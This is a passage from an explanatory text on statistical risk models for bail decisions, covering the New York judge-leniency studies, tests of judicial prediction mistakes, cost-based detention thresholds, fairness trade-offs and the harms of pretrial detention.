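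Kleinberg and colleagues point out that outcomes are missing only when the system is more lenient than the judge. If it advises jail for someone the judge released, the records show what detention would have prevented, but if it advises release for someone the judge jailed, they don't show what that person would have done if released. Their New York bail study uses two remedies for this gap.

One method is imputation, which gives each detained defendant the failure rate of released defendants with similar files. Three of the 30 released people in the example failed, so imputation predicts that seven of the 70 detained people would have failed if released. This assumes that judges did not tend to detain the riskier people among those with the same file. Suppose instead that 20 of the 70 told the judge they planned to leave the state, and 16 of those 20 would have left. If the other 50 failed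 at the usual 10 per cent, releasing all 70 would produce 21 failures, three times the imputed number.

The other remedy compares lenient judges with strict ones and doesn't require guessing how detained people would have behaved. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants. A researcher starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour is on record, and simulates jailing the ten the model recommends jailing first. If the remaining 80 missed fewer court dates than the strict judge's 80, the model chose the extra ten better than the strict judge did.

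The comparison is fair only if both judges get similar cases. In New York City, the judge who hears a case is more or less whoever is on duty. Kleinberg and colleagues grouped cases by borough, courthouse, month and day of the week, and compared judges only within the same group. There were 577 groups with at least five judges, averaging 909 cases and about 13 judges each. Within these groups, defendants' recorded characteristics did not vary systematically with the judge's leniency.

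The method also assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at noticing dangers that the file doesn't show. If they were, the model would get credit for their skill, because it starts from the people they chose to release. To check, the researchers trained a model only on defendants released by the most lenient judges and used it to predict how often defendants released by stricter judges would miss court. If the lenient judges were better at noticing hidden dangers, these predictions should have been too low, but they were close to the actual rates.

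### Judges, their copy and the risk model

The study covers 758,027 defendants whom police arrested between November 2008 and November 2013 and who then faced a release decision. The researchers set aside 203,338 cases for a final test and worked with the other 554,689. Their model used gradient-boosted decision trees, which are many small trees built in sequence, each fitted mainly to the cases that the earlier ones predicted badly. It learned to predict missed court dates from the defendant's current charge, criminal record, earlier missed court dates and age. Its inputs did not include race, employment or family.

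The model's AUC was 0.707, which is within the range of the simple tools that courts already use, so its advantage over the judges doesn't come from unusually high accuracy. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that AUC is a poor guide to whether a model can improve decisions, because the improvement also depends on how well judges already rank defendants by risk. Even a weak model would help judges who released people at random. Ordinary logistic regression also beat the judges, though the more complex model's gains were about 25 per cent larger.

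Judges released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released missed court. That alone doesn't prove the judges were wrong, because a judge who thinks jail is very harmful might knowingly release someone with a 56 per cent chance of missing court and detain only people she considers even riskier.

Comparing lenient and strict judges can test this explanation. If strict judges merely detain people at a lower level of risk, their extra detentions should come from the riskiest people whom lenient judges release. The most lenient fifth of New York's judges released 82.9 per cent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. Those extra detentions could all have come from the riskiest 12 per cent of defendants, but only about a third did. The rest came from across the whole range of predicted risk,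 including people the model rated as very low risk.

Kleinberg and colleagues then trained a predicted judge on the same files, using the judge's decision as the label instead of the missed court date. They took the defendants released by the most lenient judges and simulated detaining more of them, either in the predicted judge's order or in order of predicted risk. The table shows how far each approach reduced missed court dates below the most lenient judges' level.

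| Judges by leniency | Extra detentions (percentage points) | Fall achieved by the judges | Fall in the predicted judge's order | Fall in order of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth | 6.6 | 9.9% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| Middle fifth | 9.6 | 13.7% | 18.8% | 26.9% |
| Second strictest fifth | 13.5 | 20.6% | 25.4% | 34.9% |
| Strictest fifth | 22.3 | 30.7% | 39.9% | 49.8% |

The predicted judge beat the actual judges in every row, and the risk model beat both. In the first row, the predicted judge prevented about a third more missed court dates than the judges did with the same number of extra detentions. The judges detained 6.6 per cent more of the defendants to reduce missed court dates by 9.9 per cent. The predicted judge could have achieved the same reduction by detaining 4.7 per cent more, and the risk model by detaining 2.8 per cent more. Kleinberg and colleagues say that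 the predicted judge closes roughly half the gap between the judges and the risk model. That is about right for the detentions saved, but for missed court dates it closes only between a third and a half of the gap.

The predicted judge did this without any data on who missed court, and without seeing or hearing the defendants. So whatever moved judges away from their usual practice seems, on balance, to have made their forecasts worse. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a finding that Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6 per cent longer after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly.

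Pooling the opinions of many judges may give the copy an advantage, since a crowd often forecasts better than its members. But the researchers also built separate copies of individual judges who had each heard at least 5,000 cases, and these outperformed the actual decisions too, so pooling can't be the whole explanation. Decisions were least consistent for high-risk defendants. The predicted chance of detention varied little among low-risk people, but some high-risk people were very likely to go to jail while others with similar risk were treated as if they were safe.

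The predicted judge still falls short of the risk model because it keeps the errors that judges share. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges give too little weight to recorded facts such as the defendant's criminal record. Racial discrimination may be another shared error. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) attributes about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to racial discrimination. Its definition includes statistical discrimination, which means judging individuals by the average of their group. Leaving race out of the predicted judge's inputs wouldn't necessarily remove this discrimination, because other inputs can be related to race.

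### Ranking every defendant again

The comparison so far starts from the decisions of lenient judges and only adds detentions. A court that fully adopted the risk model would also release some people whom judges now hold, and estimating how they would behave requires imputation. In the version published in 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues report that ranking everyone by risk could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent at the same jailing rate, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 per cent at the same crime rate.

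"Crime" here means missed court dates. At the judges' release rate of 73.6 per cent, these fell from about 11.3 to 8.5 per 100 defendants. Arrests for new offences, which are closer to the ordinary meaning of crime, fell by 11.1 per cent. Arrests for violent crimes fell by 15 per cent, and those for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3 per cent, even though the model was trained only to predict missed court dates. Training it to predict murder, rape and robbery instead prevented far more of those crimes but cut missed court dates by only 3.4 per cent. A court that cares about both must still decide how much weight to give each.

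The model slightly changed the racial make-up of the jail population. Black defendants made up 48.8 per cent of all defendants, 57.3 per cent of those whom judges detained and 59.8 per cent of those whom the model would detain. The Hispanic share of the jail population fell by a little over one percentage point. When Kleinberg and colleagues adjusted the release rule to reproduce the judges' racial proportions, the rule kept almost all of the reduction in missed court dates.

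A stricter version made each group's share of the jail population equal to its share of defendants. Missed court dates then fell by 23.0 per cent instead of 24.7, a difference that the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* describes as minimal. But the adjusted rule ranks defendants separately by race, so two people with the same predicted risk could get different advice because of their race. This is direct discrimination in Winter's sense, and a court might not be allowed to adopt the rule.

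The researchers repeated the exercise with data on 151,461 felony defendants arrested in 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009, counting both rearrests and missed court dates as failures. The model reduced failures by 18.8 per cent at the same release rate, or jailing by 24.5 per cent at the same failure rate. A model trained to copy the judges again did better than the judges themselves. These gains are smaller than those in New York, and the evidence is weaker because the data don't identify individual judges, so the researchers couldn't compare lenient with strict judges and had to rely on imputation.

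### What judges know that the file leaves out

The main objection to these figures is that judges may have had good reasons for detaining people who appear low-risk in their case files. Kleinberg and colleagues tested how much hidden risk would cancel the gains. They trusted the model's predictions for as many people at each risk level as the most lenient judges released, and assumed that any further releases carried a higher risk than the model predicted. When they assumed three times the predicted risk, the fall in missed court dates shrank from 24.7 to about 18 per cent.

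The most extreme version assumes that everyone the lenient judges detained would have missed court. The 2017 working paper puts the remaining reduction at 14.4 per cent, but its failure rates, 10.49 per 100 defendants against the judges' 11.34, imply only about 7.5 per cent. Either way, some gain remains under an assumption that is almost certainly too pessimistic, since it requires lenient judges to be perfect at choosing whom to detain.

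Most of the reduction in missed dates comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges released, and their behaviour after release is on record. The 41.9 per cent cut in jailing is less certain because it comes from releasing people whom judges held, so how they would have behaved was not observed. In the worst case the cut falls to 18.5 per cent according to the working paper, or to about 11 per cent when calculated from the printed detention rates. The study therefore supports an argument for a smaller jail population less strongly than an argument for fewer missed court dates.

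Money bail complicates both figures. New York judges often set a sum instead of choosing between jail and release, so they may have meant to detain a high-risk person but misjudged how much that person could pay. The researchers therefore checked defendants whom judges had released without requiring any payment. In the riskiest 1 per cent of that group, 59.2 per cent missed court, so misjudging ability to pay doesn't explain why judges released such high-risk people. But the imputation uses the behaviour of released people, some of whom had posted bail and would lose money if they didn't return. Detained people, if released without a deposit, might miss court more often than the imputed figure suggests.

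### Other goals and Rambachan's test

Judges may also be pursuing goals that the model doesn't count, which is called the problem of omitted payoffs. In the 1,000-defendant example, suppose people with serious charges tend to commit worse crimes when they reoffend. If one of their rearrests counts as much as two rearrests of people with minor charges, a 15 per cent risk for someone with a serious charge is as bad as a 30 per cent risk for someone with a minor charge, and the two rankings do equally well. If it counts for more than two, the predicted judge's ranking is better. The apparent error shared by all the judges would then be a sensible priority that the outcome objective had left out.

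The fall in serious violence makes this explanation less likely for New York, but it can't rule out every other goal. Ashesh Rambachan, an economist at MIT, developed a test of whether any reasonable set of goals, combined with any private information, could make a judge's decisions consistent with accurate forecasts. The Jerusalem Post reported that the method appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* as *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*.

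Suppose a judge applies a single, unknown detention threshold to all young defendants. If she forecasts accurately, she releases everyone whose risk of missing court is below the threshold and detains everyone whose risk is above it. Suppose also that, among her highest-risk young defendants, 40 per cent of those she releases miss court. Her threshold must then be at least 40 per cent.

Of 100 of her lowest-risk young defendants, she detains 30 and releases 70, three of whom miss court. A lenient colleague with a similar group of 100 releases 95, of whom five miss court. Even if all five people he detained would also have missed court, the total for such a group would be at most ten. Three of the people she released missed court, so at most seven of her 30 detainees would have done so, or 23 per cent. Her threshold for detention can't be both above 40 per cent and below 23 per cent. However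 much she learned in the courtroom, she must be misjudging the risk of one group or both, unless she has other reasons for treating young defendants differently from one another.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases. Each had decided at least 5,000 cases, and together they had decided 243,118. The test was run under several assumptions about which facts could legitimately change a judge's threshold. After correcting for multiple tests, the study found that no threshold could explain the decisions of 20 per cent of the judges when the threshold could vary with race and age, and 32 per cent when it could vary with race and whether the charge was a felony. If the assumptions hold, at least a fifth of these judges were making systematic mistakes. The study doesn't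 give a figure for the city's other judges.

Where the data were informative enough to tell, the judges erred by underreacting to risk, treating low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. The largest conflicts with accurate forecasting all involved people in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk, and most involved Black defendants. The test found no mistakes for people in the middle. This fits the earlier finding that judges had the most trouble with high-risk cases, and it suggests that a court could get much of the benefit of advice by using it for only a minority of defendants.

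When Rambachan and Ludwig counted rearrests together with missed court dates, the share of judges who failed the test rose to at least 64 per cent. When they instead let judges weigh missed dates, non-violent crime and violent crime separately, the share was again at least 20 per cent. So the finding doesn't depend on judges having strictly followed New York's narrow bail law.

The test has a weakness, which the researchers acknowledge. It allows a judge to have any private information about risk, but it assumes that her goals depend only on recorded facts that the researchers specify. Suppose judges are reluctant to jail people who care for a sick parent, and these people often miss court because they can't leave the house. Judges would then knowingly release some high-risk defendants, and the test could misclassify those releases as prediction errors. Researchers have to make some assumption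 of this kind, because they could justify any decision if they let judges' goals vary with every detail of a case. Even so, the result makes it harder to explain the judges' record by private information alone.

### Simulated gains and actual courts

All the gains above assume that the court follows the ranking every time. Kleinberg and colleagues use them to gauge the possible benefit, and don't propose that a model should make the decisions. Judges who can override the advice might discard its best recommendations or correct its worst ones. The New York judges in the comparison already had some statistical help from a six-item checklist that recommended whom to release, but they seem to have given it only modest weight.

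The researchers ruled out some practical obstacles. They limited the model to the judges' release rate in each borough and three-month period, in case full jails had forced judges to release people they would otherwise have held, and the results barely changed. The gains also remained when they trained the model on cases from 2008 to 2012 and tested it on cases from early 2013.

Rambachan and Ludwig caution that all these cases predate New York's 2019 bail reform, which changed when judges may set bail. Judges now have fewer options for many defendants, so the old rate of mistakes and the size of the simulated gains may no longer apply.

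How much a court would gain also depends on how harmful it considers an unnecessary detention. Rambachan and Ludwig simulated replacing the judges who made systematic mistakes with a statistical rule. In their summary, they describe the rule as at least as good as those judges under a range of assumptions. Their detailed results are less favourable. When they compared the worst outcomes compatible with the data, the rule did better than the judges at most of the levels of harm they tried. But when they set the harm of detaining someone who would have come to court between 0.3 and 0.8 on their scale, the rule did no better than the judges or did worse.

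## Setting the cost of a crime against the cost of detention

If an objective counts only rearrests before trial, the policy that scores best is to detain everybody. In the invented court with 1,000 defendants, releasing them all would lead to an expected 175 rearrests, and each detention lowers that number, even when the person's risk of rearrest is only 5 per cent. The earlier comparison avoided this problem by fixing the number of detentions in advance. A system that also advises on how many people to detain needs a cost of detention in its objective.

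Let p be the chance that a released defendant commits an offence before trial, C the cost of that offence, and K the cost of holding the defendant until the case ends. Assume that detention prevents the offence. Release then has an expected cost of p × C, while detention costs K for certain. Detention is the cheaper option when

p × C > K, or p > K/C.

The detention threshold is therefore K/C, the cost of detaining a person divided by the cost of a rearrest. If a rearrest costs $30,000 and detention costs $6,000, counting only jail, the threshold is a 20 per cent risk of rearrest. The court would detain the 100 highest-risk people and the 200 with minor charges, whose risk is 30 per cent, leaving 65 expected rearrests among those released. Jailing the 300 people with serious charges as well would cost another $1.8 million and prevent 45 expected rearrests, which would cost $1.35 million.

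If C doubles to $60,000, the threshold falls to 10 per cent and the court detains 600 people. If C halves to $15,000, the threshold rises to 40 per cent and the court detains 100. The predictions are the same in all three cases. The prices don't always have to be exact, though. Any C between $20,000 and $40,000 leads to the same 300 detentions, because no group in this court has a risk between 15 and 30 per cent.

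When a decision concerns several kinds of event, the total expected cost is the sum of their expected costs. Suppose a defendant has a 30 per cent chance of missing court, priced at $1,000, a 10 per cent chance of committing a $2,000 theft, and a 2 per cent chance of committing a $100,000 assault. The expected cost of release is $300 + $200 + $2,000 = $2,500, which is less than the $6,000 cost of detention, so the system would advise release. Most of the total comes from the assault, the least likely event. A New York tool could lawfully count only the $300 for missing court.

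The threshold also depends on how long defendants wait for trial. The criminologist Wheeler notes in *Setting the threshold for bail decisions* that a shorter wait gives released people less time to reoffend and makes detention cheaper. A defendant with a 30 per cent risk over six months has a risk of about 6 per cent over one month, if the risk is steady. One month in jail costs $1,000, compared with $6,000 for six months, so the threshold falls from 20 per cent to 3.3 per cent. Detention is still cheaper than release, but a court that sped up its trials and kept its old threshold would release this defendant. Wheeler suggests that shorter waits might please everyone, since they lower the cost of both detention and release.

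### What a crime costs

The Home Office's *Economic and social cost of crime* (2026) estimates that a homicide in England and Wales costs £3.83 million, a rape £42,200, a robbery £10,850 and a theft from the person £1,840, all in 2019–20 prices. *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020* (Haslam, Acres and colleagues, 2026) explains that these figures combine spending on precautions such as burglar alarms, the harm to victims, and the work of the police, courts and prisons. Almost half of the total for crimes against individuals is physical and emotional harm, which has no market price. For the United States, *Incidence and Costs of Personal and Property Crimes in the USA, 2017* (Miller, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) estimates a total cost of $2.6 trillion (uncertainty range $2.2 to $3.0 trillion), three quarters of it from lost quality of life.

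Estimates for a single robbery vary far more than that range suggests. *The economic benefit of Iowa remaining a low crime state*, a report by the Common Sense Institute, a think tank, lists a cost of $27,720. *Personal costs of crime are lasting and unequal*, from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, gives an average harm of $58,606 per victim. Security Magazine's *The true cost of crime* reports an older estimate of $335,733 for an armed robbery, by researchers at Iowa State University. The table applies the formula to each estimate, with K at $6,000 and on the assumption that every rearrest in the invented court is for robbery.

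| Source of the price | Cost of one robbery | Detention threshold | People detained out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home Office | £10,850 (about $13,800) | 43% | 100 |
| Common Sense Institute | $27,720 | 22% | 300 |
| NORC | $58,606 | 10% | 600 |
| Security Magazine | $335,733 | 2% | 1,000 |

A designer could therefore cite a published cost of crime to justify jailing anywhere from one defendant in ten to all of them. The figures come from different years, but inflation explains little of the gap. The sources also rank offences differently by cost. In the Common Sense Institute table, a rape costs about eight times as much as a robbery. NORC puts sexual assault, which may be a broader category than rape, at $13,892, less than a quarter of its figure for robbery.

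The disagreement comes partly from differences in method. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, identified four main ways to estimate the cost of crime: measuring its effects on markets, using jury awards, asking people what they would pay to reduce it, and adding up separate categories of cost. Experts told GAO that current methods can't capture the full cost. NORC's *Crime Policy Needs More Cost-Benefit Analysis, Including Harms to Victims* favours observing harm to victims directly, known as a "cost of illness" approach, over using surveys and comparisons of property values.

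Mixing valuation methods is another problem. Wheeler (2026), in *Notes on Valuing the Cost of Crime*, criticises an evaluation of READI, a Chicago programme against gun violence, for combining survey answers about willingness to pay with projections of lifetime offending. The evaluation put the benefits at about $180,000 per participant, three times the cost. Wheeler contrasts such hypothetical sums with what local merchants spend on private security.

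Even a sound price needs adjusting before it goes into a bail tool. Haslam and colleagues warn that their unit costs are averages over all crimes, including those the police never record, whereas a tool trained on rearrests predicts recorded events. If each crime has a chance q of leading to an arrest, a rearrest risk of a corresponds to a/q expected crimes, ignoring false arrests. The threshold for the tool's scores is then

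q × K/C.

With q at one half, the threshold falls from 20 to 10 per cent, and the court detains 600 people instead of 300. Because q varies with policing, no single threshold on rearrest risk is right for every neighbourhood. Haslam and colleagues also leave out crimes without an individual victim, such as drug possession. An arrest for possession still counts as a failure in many rearrest labels, so someone has to set a cost for the offence, and that cost could be close to zero.

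### Choosing a ratio of errors

Officials who distrust these prices can instead say how bad one kind of error is compared with the other. A false positive is advice to detain someone who would not have offended, and a false negative is advice to release someone who then offends. A false positive costs K. A false negative costs C but saves the cost of jail, so its net cost is C − K. Let R be the cost of a false negative divided by the cost of a false positive. Then

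R = (C − K)/K, and the threshold K/C equals 1/(1 + R).

The prices in the example imply a ratio of four to one. If officials chose ten to one instead, the threshold would be 1/11, or about 9 per cent, and the hypothetical court would detain 600 people.

The statistician Richard Berk has built tools around ratios like these. In *Forecasting Domestic Violence* (2016), Berk, Sorenson and Barnes studied more than 28,000 arraignments on domestic violence charges in Philadelphia. They trained a random forest that gave more weight to missing a future arrest for domestic violence than to raising a false alarm, so the ratio shaped the model itself as well as the threshold. About 20 per cent of the people released were arrested for domestic violence again within two years. They estimated that this could fall to about 10 per cent if magistrates released only those whom the model forecast to be safe.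 That estimate doesn't hold the number of detentions fixed, so part of the fall may come from detaining more people rather than from ranking them better by risk.

William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If we use his ratio to weigh the two errors, R is 1/10 and the threshold for detention is 91 per cent, so the invented court would detain nobody. Blackstone was writing about convictions, and a few weeks in jail may require a lower standard of proof. But officials who set R at 10 should be able to explain why they would lower the threshold from 91 per cent to 9 per cent.

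A ratio of costs is easy to confuse with a ratio of counts. At the 20 per cent threshold, the ratio of costs is four to one, but the court detains 190 people who would not have been rearrested and releases 65 who will be, or about three false positives for each false negative. An official who asked for four false positives for each false negative would be asking for a different policy.

People can understand the choice and still disagree about it. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, built an interface for comparing models that balance errors differently. It improved non-experts' understanding of the trade-offs, but users chose very different models. Almost half also changed how much they trusted prediction algorithms, some trusting them more and others less. A court that lets officials choose the ratio of the cost of a crime to the cost of detention will need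 a way to settle such disagreements.

### Inferring the price from judges' decisions

A court could also infer a price from its judges' past decisions instead of stating one. A judge who releases people with a 10 per cent risk and detains people with a 15 per cent risk acts as if K/C were between the two. If K is $6,000, her implied C is between $40,000 and $60,000. *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions* (2021) similarly assumes that judges set cash bail when its expected cost is lower than the expected cost of the defendant missing court, and estimates these costs from the judges' decisions.

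The difficulty is that a judge acts on her own estimate of the risk. Suppose she believes the risk is b × p, where b is 1 if she is accurate. She detains when b × p × C > K, which means when

p > K/(b × C).

A judge's decisions reveal only the product b × C, where b is her risk estimate divided by the true risk and C is the cost she assigns to an offence. A judge who forecasts accurately and sets that cost at $60,000 detains the same people as a judge who doubles every risk and sets it at $30,000. A court may want to respect the first judge's unusual value, but the second judge needs better forecasts. Researchers can tell the two apart only with more evidence, such as judges' written forecasts, or with assumptions about which facts may affect a judge's values, as in Rambachan's test.

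The same ambiguity affects evidence about race. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a 2018 study by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang of defendants at the borderline between release and detention. If judges used the same threshold for everyone, rearrest rates at the borderline would be equal across races. They were lower for Black defendants, so judges held them to a stricter standard. The judges may have overestimated Black defendants' risk or given less weight to their freedom, and the rearrest rates alone don't show which.

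Inferring the weights in an outcome objective from judges' decisions can also lead the system to imitate the judges. In the invented court, judges detain people with serious charges far more often than people with minor ones, even though those with minor charges are twice as likely to be rearrested. A designer who assumed that the judges forecast accurately would conclude that a rearrest in the serious-charge group is more than twice as harmful. A system using that weight would also prioritize detaining people with serious charges. If the judges were merely overreacting to the charge, the system would repeat their mistake.

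### Savings without a price for crime

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, estimate the value of algorithmic bail advice in New York City without putting a price on crime. They assume the city uses better ranking only to reduce detention, so missed court dates and crime stay the same. The simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that detentions could fall by up to 40 per cent on these terms. Ludwig and colleagues assume judges using the tool would achieve a quarter of that, or 10 per cent. With 20,000 cases a year and half of the defendants detained, this comes to 1,000 fewer detentions a year.

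To value each avoided detention, they take an average jail stay of 115 days at an average cost of $1,500 a day. An almost empty jail still needs guards and heating, so they count only 20 per cent of that cost as a saving. The saving is then

115 × $1,500 × 0.2 = $34,500

per detention, or $34.5 million a year. News reports put the cost of building and introducing the tool at $2.7 million. Ludwig and colleagues raise this to $4 million and assume that the city rebuilds the tool every year, although the version introduced in 2019 was still in use in early 2024. They add $3.2 million for the defendants' freedom and earnings, a valuation that raises questions of its own.

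The measure of success is the benefit to people divided by the net cost to the government. The city saves $30.5 million, so the net cost is negative and the ratio is infinite by convention. The $30.5 million is more informative than the ratio, which would also be infinite for a tool that saved the city one dollar.

The tool would still save money under much more pessimistic assumptions. It pays for itself with only 116 fewer detentions a year. If it could cut jailing by 11 per cent instead of 40, as in the worst case for New York, there would be 275 fewer detentions, worth $9.5 million. People whom the tool helps to release might also have had shorter stays than average. If they would have stayed only 20 days, each release saves $6,000, and 1,000 releases still save more than the tool costs. If both assumptions hold, the saving falls to $1.65 million a year, and the tool pays for itself only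 if it lasts about two and a half years.

Two weaknesses in the estimate are harder to adjust for. Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge that staffing at the Rikers Island jail hardly changed as the number of people held there plummeted, so the city may take years to realise the savings. The estimated gain also depends heavily on the assumption that crime stays the same. At $7.8 million per murder, the cost in the Common Sense Institute table, five additional murders a year would cancel the whole gain.

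The tool's own recommendations are the best evidence that judges would release more people. On recent data, the city's previous tool recommended release for 31.7 per cent of Black defendants and 41.1 per cent of white defendants, while the new one recommended it for 83.9 and 83.5 per cent. Given so large a change in the advice, an increase of five percentage points in actual releases seems modest, but the formal evaluation was still under way. Ludwig also runs the research centre that helped build the tool. Ludwig and colleagues call for more research and careful testing rather than immediate adoption by cities. They add that a small town might never recover the cost of building its own tool.

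Their estimate of the cost of jail can also put the threshold above any possible risk. If K is $34,500 and C is $30,000, K/C is 115 per cent, so New York should never jail someone for an average stay to prevent one $30,000 offence, even if the offence is certain. For preventing a murder, the threshold would be less than half of one per cent.

### Equal treatment as a constraint or a price

The formula K/C contains nothing about race or sex, so it gives everyone the same threshold if K and C are the same for everyone. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, show that a single threshold is the best policy for public safety when no fairness rule applies. They treat fairness as a constraint, so the system may choose only among policies that satisfy a given rule, such as detaining the same share of each racial group. If the groups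 differ in predicted risk, that rule requires different thresholds. The court then releases some people in one group while jailing people with a lower predicted risk in another. Using data from Broward County, Florida, they found that the loss of public safety can be large.

A designer who wants a fairness rule must also decide which one, because the common measures of fairness conflict when groups have different base rates (the share of people who would be rearrested if released). A hypothetical tool used on two groups shows why.

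| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Would be rearrested if released | 40 | 20 |
| People the tool advises detaining | 40 | 20 |
| Of these, would be rearrested | 24 | 12 |
| Share of detention advice that is correct | 60% | 60% |
| Share of future rearrests prevented | 60% | 60% |
| Share of harmless people advised for detention | 16 of 60 (27%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

Advice to detain is correct equally often in both groups, and the tool prevents the same share of rearrests in each. Yet 27 per cent of harmless people in group A face advice to detain, compared with 10 per cent in group B. To lower group A's rate to 10 per cent, the tool would have to flag only six harmless people in that group. If it still caught the same 24 future rearrests, its advice to detain would then be correct 80 per cent of the time for group A and 60 per cent for group B. Better engineering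 can shrink these gaps, but whether a tool or a human judge makes the predictions, the gaps disappear entirely only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

A common threshold can therefore lead to large differences in treatment between people who would behave the same way. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, estimated these differences for a machine-learning model of New York bail cases that did not use race as an input. Because outcomes are missing for detained people, they looked at how outcomes changed from stricter to more lenient judges and extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. At the city's usual release rate, the model recommended releasing white defendants 8 percentage points more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. A simpler regression model, inspired by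 a widely used pretrial tool, gave a similar result.

Officials can also give unequal treatment a weight in the objective, as in the Santa Clara study of rides to court. Yu and colleagues measured disparity as the gap between Black and white defendants in the number of false positives or false negatives, whichever gap was larger. Cutting it from 158 to 21 raised the total number of errors from 1,253 to 1,651, or about three extra errors for each point of disparity removed. With a weight, officials can stop when a further reduction would add too many errors. A constraint requires the chosen degree of equality however many errors it adds, which is a better fit where the law treats equal treatment as a right.

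Public opinion offers only limited help in weighing crime against detention. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States about automated decisions in prison sentencing, hiring, mortgages and medical insurance. Participants' preferred trade-offs depended heavily on the setting. They also tended to regard an unfair result as an inaccurate one, although the technical literature usually treats fairness and accuracy as competing goals.

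### When the label itself is unfair

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, defend a view close to the participants'. Researchers usually calculate the cost of fairness by counting how many more rearrests a tool fails to predict under a fairness constraint. But if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, rearrests overstate their risk of offending, and a constraint that lowers their scores could bring the predictions closer to actual offending. They cite figures showing that Black people make up 29 per cent of drug arrests but about 12.5 per cent of people who use illegal drugs.

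Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude from tests on COMPAS records that common models amplify bias. Black defendants were about 2.1 times as likely as others to have a high-risk rating in the original data, and about 2.7 times as likely in the predictions of a logistic regression trained on those data. Turning graded risks into yes-or-no ratings may explain part of the increase. Similarly, if judges detain 70 of 100 similar defendants, a rule that follows the majority detains all 100. When Cofone and Khern-am-nuai adjusted the model to give Black and other defendants high-risk ratings at similar rates, accuracy fell by 31 per cent for Black defendants and 4.5 per cent for others.

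The article's error counts are ambiguous because it defines "false positive" in two opposite ways. An early part uses the term for a low-risk person rated high-risk, and the conclusion uses it for a high-risk person rated low-risk. Only the conclusion's definition fits the argument. Under that definition, the adjustment cut the number of people wrongly rated high-risk from 90 to 3 and raised the number rated low-risk who were rearrested within two years from 231 to 421.

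The threshold formula gives a rough estimate of this change's cost. The adjusted model gives 277 fewer high-risk ratings, which would save about $1.7 million if a court jailed everyone with such a rating at $6,000 each. The 190 additional rearrests among people rated low-risk would cost $5.7 million if each represented a real $30,000 offence. The change therefore saves money overall only if fewer than about 29 per cent of those rearrests represent such an offence. That is plausible if most are for drug possession, but much less so if most are for robbery.

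The test also doesn't separate the effect of fairness from the effect of leniency. Both Black defendants and others received fewer high-risk ratings after the adjustment, and a more lenient tool would miss more rearrests even if it didn't use race. A cleaner comparison would hold the number of high-risk ratings fixed.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that a fairness constraint doesn't reduce public safety if it removes no more than the distortion in the arrest data. They accept that a constraint could correct too much or too little. The size of the distortion is unknown, because no reliable records show who commits crimes. Their argument is therefore a good reason to doubt large estimates of how much fairness constraints reduce public safety, but it doesn't establish that the reduction is zero. They also draw on research suggesting that a prediction problem almost always has several equally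 accurate models, some with smaller racial gaps than others. A designer can look for a model with a smaller gap before deciding how much accuracy to give up.

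## Including harm to defendants and their families

The $6,000 that the invented court counts for each detention covers only the jail's expenses. It stays the same if the 45-year-old woman loses her job while she waits for her trial, or if her son has to move in with an aunt. Such losses are side effects, changes that result from pursuing an objective but aren't counted in it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) discusses the problem under this name and gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room. If the robot's reward depends only on the box, it may learn a route that knocks over a vase. Likewise, a bail system rewarded only for preventing rearrests can damage jobs, homes and families.

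### How a short stay in jail causes harm

A detained person loses their liberty immediately and can suffer other losses within a day. *Proposals for Improving the U.S. Pretrial System* (Dobbie and Yang, 2019) quotes a defence lawyer whose clients can lose service jobs by missing one day of work. Clients who live in shelters lose their places if they miss curfew, and children and elderly relatives go without care.

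Shorter waits for trial reduce the harm to defendants less than they reduce the cost of jail, because so much of the harm occurs early in detention. In the earlier example, the defendant had a 6 per cent risk over one month, and detention cost $1,000, which was cheaper than release. If the first few days also cost the defendant $6,000 in lost work and housing, the month of detention costs $7,000. The threshold for detention then rises to about 23 per cent, and release is much cheaper.

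Jail also changes plea bargaining. Suppose a man is in jail for a theft he denies, and his trial is two months away. The prosecutor offers him a sentence of time served, meaning the two weeks he has already spent in jail, if he pleads guilty. If he accepts, he goes home today with a criminal record. If he refuses, he spends two more months in jail, even if the jury then acquits him. If the judge had released him at the start, refusing would have meant little more than a few trips to court. An innocent man with a good defence might therefore accept an offer in jail that he would have rejected at home.

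Many detained people are never convicted. In the 75 largest American counties, about one in five detained felony defendants are later acquitted or have their charges dismissed, according to *The US Pretrial System* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021).

### The effect of detention in Miami and Philadelphia

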